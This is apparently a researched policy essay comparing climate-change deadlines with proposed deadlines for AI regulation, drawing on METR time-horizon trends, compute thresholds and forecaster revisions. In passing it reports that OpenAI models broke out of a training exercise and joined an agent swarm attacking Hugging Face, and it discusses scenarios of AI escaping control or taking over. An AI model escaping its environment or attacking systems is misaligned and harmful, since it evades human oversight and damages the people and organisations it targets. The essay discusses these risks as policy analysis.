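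*Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) tested whether people respond more to a warning that gives the time left ("in seven years") than to one that gives the year ("by 2030"). In a field experiment, a news app sent 23,035 users a notification warning that drought would displace 700 million people, with either the year or the time left. Among users who saw the time left, 2.5% opened the article, compared with 1.9% of those who saw the year. That is about a third more readers, but only six more per thousand users.

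In another of their experiments, 295 people chose which of two charities for endangered animals should receive $100. The charity for Andean bears was chosen by 54% of people who were told how many years away the bears' expected extinction was, and by 41% of those who were given the calendar year. The extinction also felt closer to people who saw the number of years. Tetik and Faro found this effect only for threats. A future sum of money feels further away when people are told it will come "in five months" than when they are told the month, and the wording made no clear difference when people read that the bears would still be thriving in 40 years.

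This may help explain why "twelve years" caught on more than the "2030" in the IPCC's summary. It was also unusual phrasing for a climate prediction, since 93% of the online news articles that Tetik and Faro analysed gave dates. But a countdown needs updating every year. Anyone who repeated "twelve years" in 2021 had moved the deadline to 2033, probably without noticing. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) recommends that researchers and policymakers talk about the time left because it increases engagement. This advice goes further than the clicks and donations alone can support, as neither shows whether someone would accept a higher fuel tax. The experiments also tested forecasts of when harm would occur, whereas "twelve years" became famous as a deadline for action.

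Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases in the name of their own child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. A countdown might likewise provoke an emotional response without increasing political support.

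In a much larger international experiment on climate messages, the effects were mostly small and varied between countries. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that stressing the scientific consensus raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada, so a result for deadlines from one online panel may not hold elsewhere. But none of this research on fear, empathy or consensus tests a deadline, so it can't show that deadlines cause despair either.

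Kohl's experiment also can't show how people respond once a deadline has passed, because its participants read about one that was still years away. Someone who hears "there is still time, but not much" may feel capable, but may feel very differently on hearing that the time has run out. Evidence about that response has to come from warnings whose dates have passed.

### One hundred months

On 1 August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started an online clock that counted down 100 months, to 1 December 2016. The campaign made at least two different claims about the end date. According to the foundation's technical note, *One Hundred Months* (2008), greenhouse gas concentrations would then begin to exceed a point at which it was "no longer likely" that people could avert potentially irreversible climate change. The campaign summed up its message as "We have 100 months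 to save our climate" and warned of a point of no return. Andrew Simms, who led the campaign, wrote more cautiously in *The Guardian* that the world "could reach a tipping point for the beginnings of runaway climate change" (extract reproduced in Resilience's *Climate & Environment*, 2008).

Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) explains where the number came from. A 2006 analysis had estimated that the world was unlikely to keep warming to 2°C once greenhouse gases passed 400 parts per million of CO2 equivalent. The campaigners counted the months until the total would reach that level, starting from the 2007 concentration and assuming that emissions would grow by 3.3% a year. They also added 19 parts per million by the end of the century for feedbacks in the climate system. This was the bottom of a range that went up to 200, so they could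 fairly call their estimate conservative.

As a statement about physics, the claim was wrong, or at least much too early. The IPCC's threshold for "likely" is 66%, so a fall from 67% to 65% would be enough to make the technical note correct, but few people would call that a point of no return. Later estimates also cast doubt on the 400 threshold. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 1,150 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020 and have a 67% chance of staying below 2°C. That is 27 years of emissions at the current rate.

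There were doubts within the campaign well before it ended. At the halfway point in October 2012, 50 politicians, campaigners and think-tank staff signed an open letter in *The Guardian* repeating the warning. One of them, Joe Smith of the Open University, told Carbon Brief that he did not think climate science could determine when a critical threshold had been passed. He had signed because he thought that any definition of "dangerous" climate change was a political act and that politics was the right place for urgency.

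When the time ran out, Simms did not announce that it was too late, but in January 2017 asked leading climate scientists and analysts, in *A cat in hell's chance*, whether the world was still likely to stay below 2°C. None thought so. Piers Forster, who now leads the annual update of the carbon budget, placed it "on the fanciful edge of plausible". Among the more hopeful, one said only that success was still possible, and another only that current concentrations did not rule it out.

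This vindicates Simms less than it appears to, because he had changed the question. The technical note was about the concentration of gases in the air, but many of the scientists he asked were judging governments. Gavin Schmidt of NASA, for example, said that efforts so far did not match the goal. Simms's article even includes an estimate by Kevin Anderson, a professor of climate change, that energy systems could still emit about 650 billion tonnes and keep warming within 2°C, which was 18 years of emissions at the current rate. Simms concluded that the target remained "at least, possible" and called for swift action, much as he had in 2008.

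In *Deadline-ism*, the climate scholar Mike Hulme (2016), who later co-wrote the paper with Asayama, drew the opposite conclusion from the same day. He saw no meaningful sense in which 2°C had been likely before the clock stopped and unlikely after it, and he thought nobody could know when such a threshold had been crossed, if it existed at all. His deeper objection was that a countdown bases the reason to act on a claim to know the future, when it should rest on care and duty. People can act on a duty at any time, but it seems to lapse once a deadline has passed.

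Hulme also noticed that new dates quickly replaced the old one. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said in 2006 that the world had 10 to 15 years to avoid catastrophic tipping points. By the time the clock stopped, others were proposing deadlines of 2020, 2036 and 2050.

### Three years

The 2020 date soon became more prominent. In *Three Years to Safeguard Our Climate*, Figueres, Schellnhuber and colleagues (2017) set six milestones for that year, in energy, transport, land use, industry, infrastructure and finance. Christiana Figueres had been the UN's climate chief during the Paris talks. She and her co-authors admitted that their goals might be "idealistic at best, unrealistic at worst", but hoped that focusing on them would unleash ingenuity.

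The warning that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable applied only if emissions rose or stayed level after 2020. The B Team's *Christiana Figueres* (2017), an announcement by a business group to which Figueres belonged, states that condition in its first sentence, but its headline, "Three years to stop dangerous climate change", leaves it out. The following year, Guterres warned the UN of the risks of not changing course by 2020, according to Quartz's *Cities are set to miss 80 percent of their 2020 emission reduction*.

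Unlike the 100-month campaign, this one could fail visibly, because anyone could check its milestones. Ge, Lebling and colleagues (2019) checked them for the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, almost two years before they were due. Their report, *Tracking Progress of the 2020 Climate Turning Point*, found progress towards many milestones but not enough to meet most of them. For instance, edie reported that electric vehicles made up 1.4% of sales, while the milestone was 15% of new cars. News coverage was gloomier. *World to miss 2020 climate 'turning point'* (Galey, 2019) reported that the world was about to miss its "best chance" of preventing runaway climate change.

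CO2 emissions fell by about 5% in 2020 because of the pandemic, but they soon recovered, and six years later they were heading for a new record. Electric cars passed the 15% milestone in 2023, about three years late. So the condition in the essay came true, and its conclusion was partly right. UNEP has since ruled out staying below 1.5°C, but it still has scenarios for staying below 2°C. Even the 1.5°C limit became steadily harder to meet before and after 2020, rather than suddenly unattainable at the end of that year.

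By then, campaigners and officials mostly talked about 2030. The 2020 date drew criticism from both sides of the climate debate. The conservative Western Journal had already mocked it as a shrinking deadline, and Legal Planet, which supports climate policy, cited the deadline's passing to argue that such dates are dangerous.

### Whether the lapsed dates damaged trust

These cases show that opponents quote lapsed deadlines and that some supporters find them embarrassing, but none includes a measurement of trust in climate science before and after a date passed. A good test would survey the same people both times and compare those who had heard of the deadline with those who had not. A general fall in trust would not show that the missed deadline was the cause. The 2020 date, for instance, passed during a pandemic that also changed how people saw scientists.

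So far, indirect evidence suggests that an expired deadline does little damage among the wider public. People must remember a deadline to feel misled by it, and few people in the East Anglia survey could identify the 2025 deadline even before that year arrived. The timing of the largest climate protests, two to three years after the 100-month clock ran out, also counts against the cry-wolf theory. The failed countdown clearly did not make a new one impossible. But most of the school strikers were small children when the countdown began in 2008 and may never have heard of it, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that people forgive a false alarm.

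The damage may be greatest among the people who took a deadline most seriously. Kenny and Geese found that younger and more worried people were better at identifying the 2025 date. They resemble the young campaigners Myles Allen worried about in 2019, when he asked in a conversation with Herr how disillusioned they would be if they discovered in five years that the twelve-year story was wrong. Earlier deadlines, such as the "300 days to save the planet" before the Paris conference, had been about a negotiation. Allen thought the twelve-year deadline was new because it seemed to mean that something bad would happen to the planet itself at a particular time. The 100-month clock had come close to implying the same thing, though to a smaller audience.

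Allen also feared that people might still believe the scientists but decide that cutting emissions had been tried and had failed, leaving only geoengineering. He called this conclusion very misleading, because emissions can always be reduced further. A poll that measured only trust in climate scientists would not detect this reaction.

The date most people have heard of, 2030, has not yet passed. It was the most common answer in Britain, Canada and Chile and tied for first in Germany, and it is close to the current estimate of when long-term warming will reach 1.5°C. People who expected only that much warming may feel that the scientists were right, but those who expected the end of the world will not. Researchers still have about three years to ask people which of the two they expect.

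## How dates are derived from AI forecasts

Dividing the remaining carbon budget by annual emissions gives the number of years until a climate deadline. Setting a date for AI rules takes four steps: picking a capability that would make rules necessary, forecasting when AI systems will have it, subtracting the time governments need to write the rules and bring them into force, and announcing the result.

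The date depends heavily on which capability is chosen, because systems that write software unaided, systems that run AI research and systems that beat professionals at nearly all office work may arrive years apart. To forecast when that capability will arrive, a legislator can extend a measured trend, ask experts or use a company's plan. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is a target the company can change, but quoting only the year makes it sound like a forecast. Climate policy offers very different precedents for how long rules take to make. The German parliament rewrote its climate law within two months of a court ruling, while the Paris Agreement took 21 annual conferences.

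### A worked example

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It describes how hard a task is for people,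 not how long the model can work alone.

Suppose a legislator wants rules in force before AI systems can do a month of software work. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Doubling that repeatedly gives 24, 48, 96 and 192 hours, so the target lies between the third and fourth doublings:

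number of doublings = log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

METR (2026) gives three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the trend goes. Multiplying each by 3.8 and counting from February 2026 gives three crossing dates. The last column subtracts an assumed two years for legislation.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Latest start for a two-year law |
|---|---|---|---|
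| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | January 2025 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | June 2025 |
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | February 2026 |

Every date in the last column has passed. Even on the slowest trend, the legislator would have had to begin in the month the model came out. A government that started in December 2026 and took two years would finish ten months after the latest of the three crossing dates.

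Climate modellers had a similar problem in 2022, when the emissions peak required in most of their models was already two years in the past. A legislator whose calculated deadline has already passed can assume faster law-making, choose a more advanced capability that will take longer to arrive, or ask for rules as soon as possible. All three are defensible, but the announced date depends more on that choice than on METR's data.

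### How uncertain the crossing date is

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate and reports that METR staff consider the estimate extremely noisy. A working month is about five doublings from 5 hours and 1.3 doublings from 66 hours. Combined with the three doubling times, these figures put the crossing anywhere from June 2026 to October 2028.

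Still, an error in the starting value shifts the crossing date by less than its size suggests, because progress compounds. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times never changed by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the crossing date by between three and a half and eight months, depending on the doubling time. Choosing a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 shifts it by 13 months, and no reanalysis of past data can show which pace will continue.

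The choice of test tasks also affects the date. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised dozens of the old ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 then fell from 165 days to 131. In the worked example, that change alone would bring the crossing forward from October 2027 to June 2027. Re-estimates of the carbon budget have likewise moved its exhaustion date without any change in emissions.

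A more serious limitation is that METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Going from 12 to 16 hours is 0.4 of a doubling, so nearly nine-tenths of the doublings between 12 hours and a working month lay beyond what METR could measure well. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest.

METR has since tried to extend the scale. On 20 November, it published its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still follow an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*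 (2026).

Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

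Models passed through that easy stretch just when the trend looks fastest. METR estimates a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from 2024, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. This may partly explain the 89-day doubling time, in which case January 2027 is too early. But the easy stretch can't explain the later rise from one hour to about twelve, which took roughly a year.

### What a month-long horizon would mean

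METR's time horizons measure performance on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, not danger. The task lengths are based on how long the work takes people who are new to the project. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. A legislator who bases a law on a time horizon needs a separate argument for why a model that can do a month of such work would be dangerous when one that can do a week of it is not.

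Serious incidents have happened before models reached that threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a training exercise and joined a large group of AI agents in a cyberattack on the technology firm Hugging Face, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. At that point nobody had measured a time horizon close to a working month. A model might also pass the threshold without doing harm if its developer kept it secure.

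The horizon may be much shorter on the messier work people do in their jobs. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often AI agents complete the company's research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures allow a second version of the worked example. With a 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks, the 50% horizon in October 2026 was probably about 2.5 hours. Reaching a working month would then take six doublings. At METR's three doubling times, agents would reach it in April 2028, December 2028 or January 2030, 15 to 23 months later than in the first version. The calculation is crude because OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates, and METR's doubling times may not apply to OpenAI's tasks.

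Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap between forecast and actual ability is growing. He finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than these forecasts implied.

OpenAI's success rates support him better than the change in them over time does. Agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could manage at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least close to METR's slowest trend.

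In its November update, METR also found that models do better at work a computer can check than at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, works best where success is easy to check.

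The best metric for a law therefore depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so METR's chart may be the better guide for rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's figures are probably more relevant to rules on AI systems that take over AI research, because choosing what to study requires judgement.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems learn to write code by themselves in 2027 and then speed up their own development. The group, which now works as the AI Futures Project, called 2027 the most likely year, though some members expected it to take longer. By January 2026 they had moved their forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and gave 2034 for superintelligence, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването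 на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*. Later in 2026 they moved their median dates for an automated coder earlier.

The most recent revisions followed a report on Anthropic, the company behind Claude. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express reports that scores for Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it.

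Some specialists had expected much less. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The case for an acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released, so a legislator who waits for a capability to appear in a public model may learn of it months late.

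Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Many forecasters nevertheless changed their dates within weeks.

Zvi describes several of these changes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Zvi puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, which he presents as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project.

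In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) revised his views strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate until it produced superintelligence. In his view, a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would hold AI back, but a shortage could still do so later. A single date tends to merge these two milestones, which matters for legislation because a government might have years between them or only months.

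Other forecasts pointed to later dates. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected date for "weakly general AI" had moved later since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, reported a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. Its demanding definition requires AI to beat even strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, so their participants may have changed their minds since.

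Some of these dates are compatible because they refer to different milestones. An automated coder could arrive in 2028, and an AI that beats professionals at everything from law to accounting could arrive in 2050. But legislators can cite whichever date supports the deadline they want, early or late, and truthfully call it an expert forecast.

Even when the same people forecast the same capability, the date can move by years within months. A legislator who trusted the AI Futures forecast in January 2026 could reasonably have planned for 2030, but would have had to reconsider before the end of the year. Zvi therefore thinks a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it would fail if they did.

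### Where three demands got their dates

Public demands for AI rules don't always follow the four steps. In September 2025, during the annual meeting of world leaders at the UN, a group of scientists and public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. The appeal warned that AI would become harder to control in the coming years but didn't name a year for any capability. The deadline left time for an international AI summit in India in February 2026 and a UN meeting on AI governance that July, which suggests that it was based more on the diplomatic calendar than on a forecast.

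The end of 2026 happens to fall just before the earliest crossing date in the worked example, which shows that a date can look derived from a trend when it was not. Governments are unlikely to meet the end-of-2026 deadline, since in late November the UN Secretary-General was still asking them to develop a framework for AI risks.

António Guterres made that request on 23 November at a conference in Barbados. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as asking countries to develop the framework "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. News reports mention no forecast behind the date. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, his reason was that the ability to govern AI must evolve as quickly as the technology. That reason supports acting soon, but it would equally support a deadline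 of six or eighteen months.

The request isn't based on a summit timetable either. Two months earlier, Guterres had said there was no time to prepare an AI summit for that month's UN meeting and that he wanted one "at the right moment", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. A year seems to be his judgement of what is urgent and feasible. He will leave office at the end of 2026, before that deadline, and plans to advise his successor to make sure that AI is properly regulated, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

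Within hours, news reports were wording his deadline differently. His phrase "within the next year" gives governments until November 2027, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) kept that meaning. The Brussels Times wrote "by next year", which a reader could take to mean in the five weeks left in 2026.

Of the three demands, the one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to being based on a forecast. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on AI companies to slow down, and he has spoken of gaining "an extra year or two". Common Dreams quotes the warning behind his appeal, in which he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The warning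 gives a timeframe for a capability, although he described what could happen rather than what he expected.

Amodei had to judge the "extra year or two" separately from that warning, because a forecast of when the danger arrives can't show how long the work of preventing it will take. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay, with a five-part proposal for what AI legislation should include.

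His approach does change the timing, because it delays the capability instead of speeding up the law. Counted from September 2026, his warning covers March to September 2027. Common Dreams reported that Congress was unlikely to consider AI legislation before January 2027. If a bill then took two years, it would take effect in January 2029, well after that period. If a slowdown gained one or two years, the period would move to between March 2028 and September 2029, and the law might take effect in time.

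## Where the comparison between carbon and AI holds and where it fails

The date when a carbon budget runs out comes from a count of tonnes emitted, a measured relation between emissions and warming, and a warming limit that governments have agreed on. AI has no settled equivalent of any of these. The comparison holds better in other ways, because people can slow both emissions and AI development, and waiting to act makes both problems harder.

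### Tonnes and calculations

Because CO2 accumulates, *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026), a finance paper, calls climate change a "canonical global stock externality". Researchers count the additions closely. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) puts the year's total at 38.0 billion tonnes, or 104 million tonnes a day, a fall of 0.1% from 2025. (The total is lower than the 42 billion tonnes behind the carbon budgets, apparently because it leaves out land use.)

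The closest candidate for an AI equivalent is training compute, the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. It is easy to measure because cloud providers already meter, log and bill it, as Joel Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), an article for the World Economic Forum. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, required safety reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

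But these thresholds apply to one model at a time. Two countries' emissions add up to more warming, but two models each trained with half the threshold amount of compute don't add up to one dangerous model. There is no world total from which to subtract past use to find what remains.

A fixed compute threshold also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the law covers every training run above 10²⁵. Developers could reach the capability without crossing the legal threshold after about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. The climate equivalent would be the warming per tonne of CO₂ (the TCRE) at least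 tripling every year.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* estimates that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training may take only 10²⁴ with these methods. The existing thresholds don't count this later compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that the practice "threatens to break this entire approach", though an older model given 100,000 times as much compute might not be able to use most of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

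Defenders of compute thresholds know about these problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk, and argues for using it over tests of a model's abilities because no set of tests can cover every danger. It also argues that regulators should be able to revise the threshold quickly. Other researchers would drop such thresholds or use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus among researchers on this question.

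So a compute threshold can help decide which models a law covers, but it can't show when the law is due.

### From a test score to harm

The TCRE is uncertain, but it has a physical explanation, and scientists can turn its range into a separate budget for each level of risk.

For AI, the same calculation needs two relations. The first is between compute and capability, where researchers have found regular patterns known as scaling laws. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, some researchers stress that these are empirical observations rather than scientific laws. This is a reason to be cautious about long extrapolations, but a regular pattern can support a short forecast even if nobody can explain it.

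The second relation, from capability to harm, is much weaker. In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about 2023, Steve Newman writes that one of the main differences between the two problems is that people can measure global warming objectively, but not AI capabilities and especially not AI risks. Governments can estimate that another year of emissions adds about 0.02°C of warming, but they can't estimate how much danger another doubling of METR's time horizon adds.

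AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a partial remedy. The government would measure the most capable models on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and use the results to adjust its rules on how companies allocate compute. Some of the tests would stay private to make the score harder to game. With an official index, everyone would be debating when models will cross the same threshold. Someone would still have to decide which score is too high, with far less evidence than governments had when they chose 1.5°C.

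### Slowing the clock

If the world halves its emissions, the carbon budget lasts twice as long. Dangerous AI capabilities would presumably arrive later if AI companies slowed down, and Amodei's hope of gaining "an extra year or two" depends on this. In both cases, a deadline can move because people acted on it, so a later date may be a sign of success.

A limit on compute slows only part of AI progress, however. Suppose more hardware and better algorithms each triple the best model's effective compute every year, multiplying it by nine together. If governments froze the hardware, better algorithms would still triple effective compute each year, and a hundredfold gain would take about four years instead of two. Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

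Slowing down alone also has different effects in the two cases. Warming depends on everyone's total emissions, so a country that cuts its own emissions slightly delays the date when the carbon budget runs out, even if no other country follows. A dangerous AI capability arrives when the first developer reaches it, so only the leading company can delay it by slowing down alone, and by no more than its lead over the next company.

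This makes agreement more important for AI, though it may also be easier to reach. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter, "at least for now". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead lists "more diverse actors" among the reasons AI is harder to govern than the climate. The two may be describing different stages, training and use. By Barnett's figures, training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which few companies can afford, but running the finished model takes only a few chips.

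A small number of parties doesn't help if the largest refuse. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that the United States and China may have less political will to limit themselves on AI than on climate. The Kyoto Protocol could reduce some emissions without the United States, but an AI treaty without one of the two leading countries might hardly change when a capability first appears.

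Because few actors are involved, an early deadline can be justified without forecasting AI capabilities. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects the chips to spread, and thinks widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. A government could set a date for registering chips because they will be harder to find later, whatever AI models can do by then.

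### What a missed date costs

Newman thinks most AI risks resemble warming because each increase in capability brings a little more spam, job loss and automated crime. He makes an exception for the point at which an AI system could escape human control. Since nobody knows where that point lies, he concludes that it can't serve as a safety target and that any specific goal will be arbitrary. He sees the 1.5°C and 2°C warming limits as "rallying cries" too.

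A law that takes effect on the median forecast date for a dangerous AI capability has an even chance of coming too late. Governments that plan for an even chance of exceeding 1.5°C risk somewhat more warming, and if they fail they can still try to stop at 1.6°C. Few people would accept the same odds if the harm were an abrupt and permanent loss of control over AI. Anyone who believes in that danger should set the law's date by counting back from an early date that forecasters consider unlikely but possible, even though the law will then probably take effect well before it is needed.

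Barnett recommends a conservative approach for a similar reason, since it may be impossible to know when the world reaches a "point of no return". Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar case using climate economics. It cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2014 that even a small chance of climate catastrophe could justify strong policies. It calls AI "climate change on steroids" because the worst outcomes could come within years instead of decades. Weitzman's argument supports acting before anyone is certain, but it doesn't provide a date for doing so. It also has to allow for the downsides of acting too early. As the climate campaigner remarks, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas delaying AI may postpone large benefits.

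Much therefore depends on whether an abrupt loss of control is a realistic danger, and the climate record can't settle that. The campaigner suspects, from the experience of 1.5°C, that nobody will be able to identify a moment when AI turns from safe to dangerous. But climate damage worsens gradually, and software may behave differently.

Carbon and AI also differ in how much people can undo. Carbon removal can partly reverse an overshoot, at a cost that people can at least estimate. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it can't recall the copies. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett argues that even an unreleased model is hard to take back, because a government that had deleted every copy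 could not prove to its rivals that it had done so.

He lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and grades each by how easily they could reverse it:

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Better algorithms; the release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Untracked chips; a society that depends on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | Companies' political influence; states that refuse inspection |

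The grades are one researcher's judgement, but if they are roughly right, governments can repair political failures more easily than technical ones, since three of the five political developments are reversible and only one of the other ten is. A treaty signed a year late might still work, but a law on releasing dangerous models can't prevent a release that happened a week before it took effect.

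People can still limit the damage once a dangerous AI model is in circulation. *Notes from the other existential risk* calls it regrettable that climate campaigners long treated adaptation, such as building flood defences, as surrender. It quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI who urge societies to adapt to advanced AI too, because controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. A deadline for repairing the software in hospitals and power stations, for example, would still be worth meeting after such a model was released.

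### Months instead of decades

Britain's Climate Change Act sets emission limits for five years at a time. On the slowest of METR's trends, AI time horizons would double about nine times in five years. If a model had a 12-hour time horizon at the start of that period, its successor at the end would have a horizon of nearly four working years. The trend may not last that long, but a law that copied the Act's five-year periods could be out of date before the first period ended.

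Measurements of AI progress can also arrive too late to act on. One proposed warning sign is a sharp rise in the pace of AI progress, which might mean that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) acknowledges that this test is backward-looking. A new model's improved score reflects the help of older models, because researchers could not use the new model until they had built it. By the time a regulator sees the score, the new model can already be speeding up work on the next one.

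One advantage of fast feedback is that it exposes bad forecasts sooner. It took years of data to show that the 2018 estimate for reaching 1.5°C was about a decade too late. Anyone who predicts an AI capability for 2027 will soon know whether they were right. Unless the capability arrives early, a government that has chosen the wrong date can find out in time to change it.

### Those who have drawn the comparison

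Most writers who compare climate and AI policy look for institutions or tactics to copy, and hardly any discuss deadlines. Christoph comes closest to naming a deadline. He proposes a market modelled on the EU's carbon trading system, in which a regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs over a given period and developers would trade permits for it. Independent evaluators would adjust how many permits each developer needs, so that one with strong safeguards might need half a permit per unit of compute and a careless one two.

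Christoph admits that "compute is not harm" and that the EU issued too many carbon permits at first, which made their price crash. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. But algorithmic progress creates a difficulty for a compute cap that a carbon cap does not have. Even at the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, the regulator would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year just to keep capabilities level. Christoph calls the next two to three years "a narrow window", which would close around 2028 or 2029. He bases this on how export controls, industrial policy and investment are reshaping the supply of chips, not on a capability forecast.

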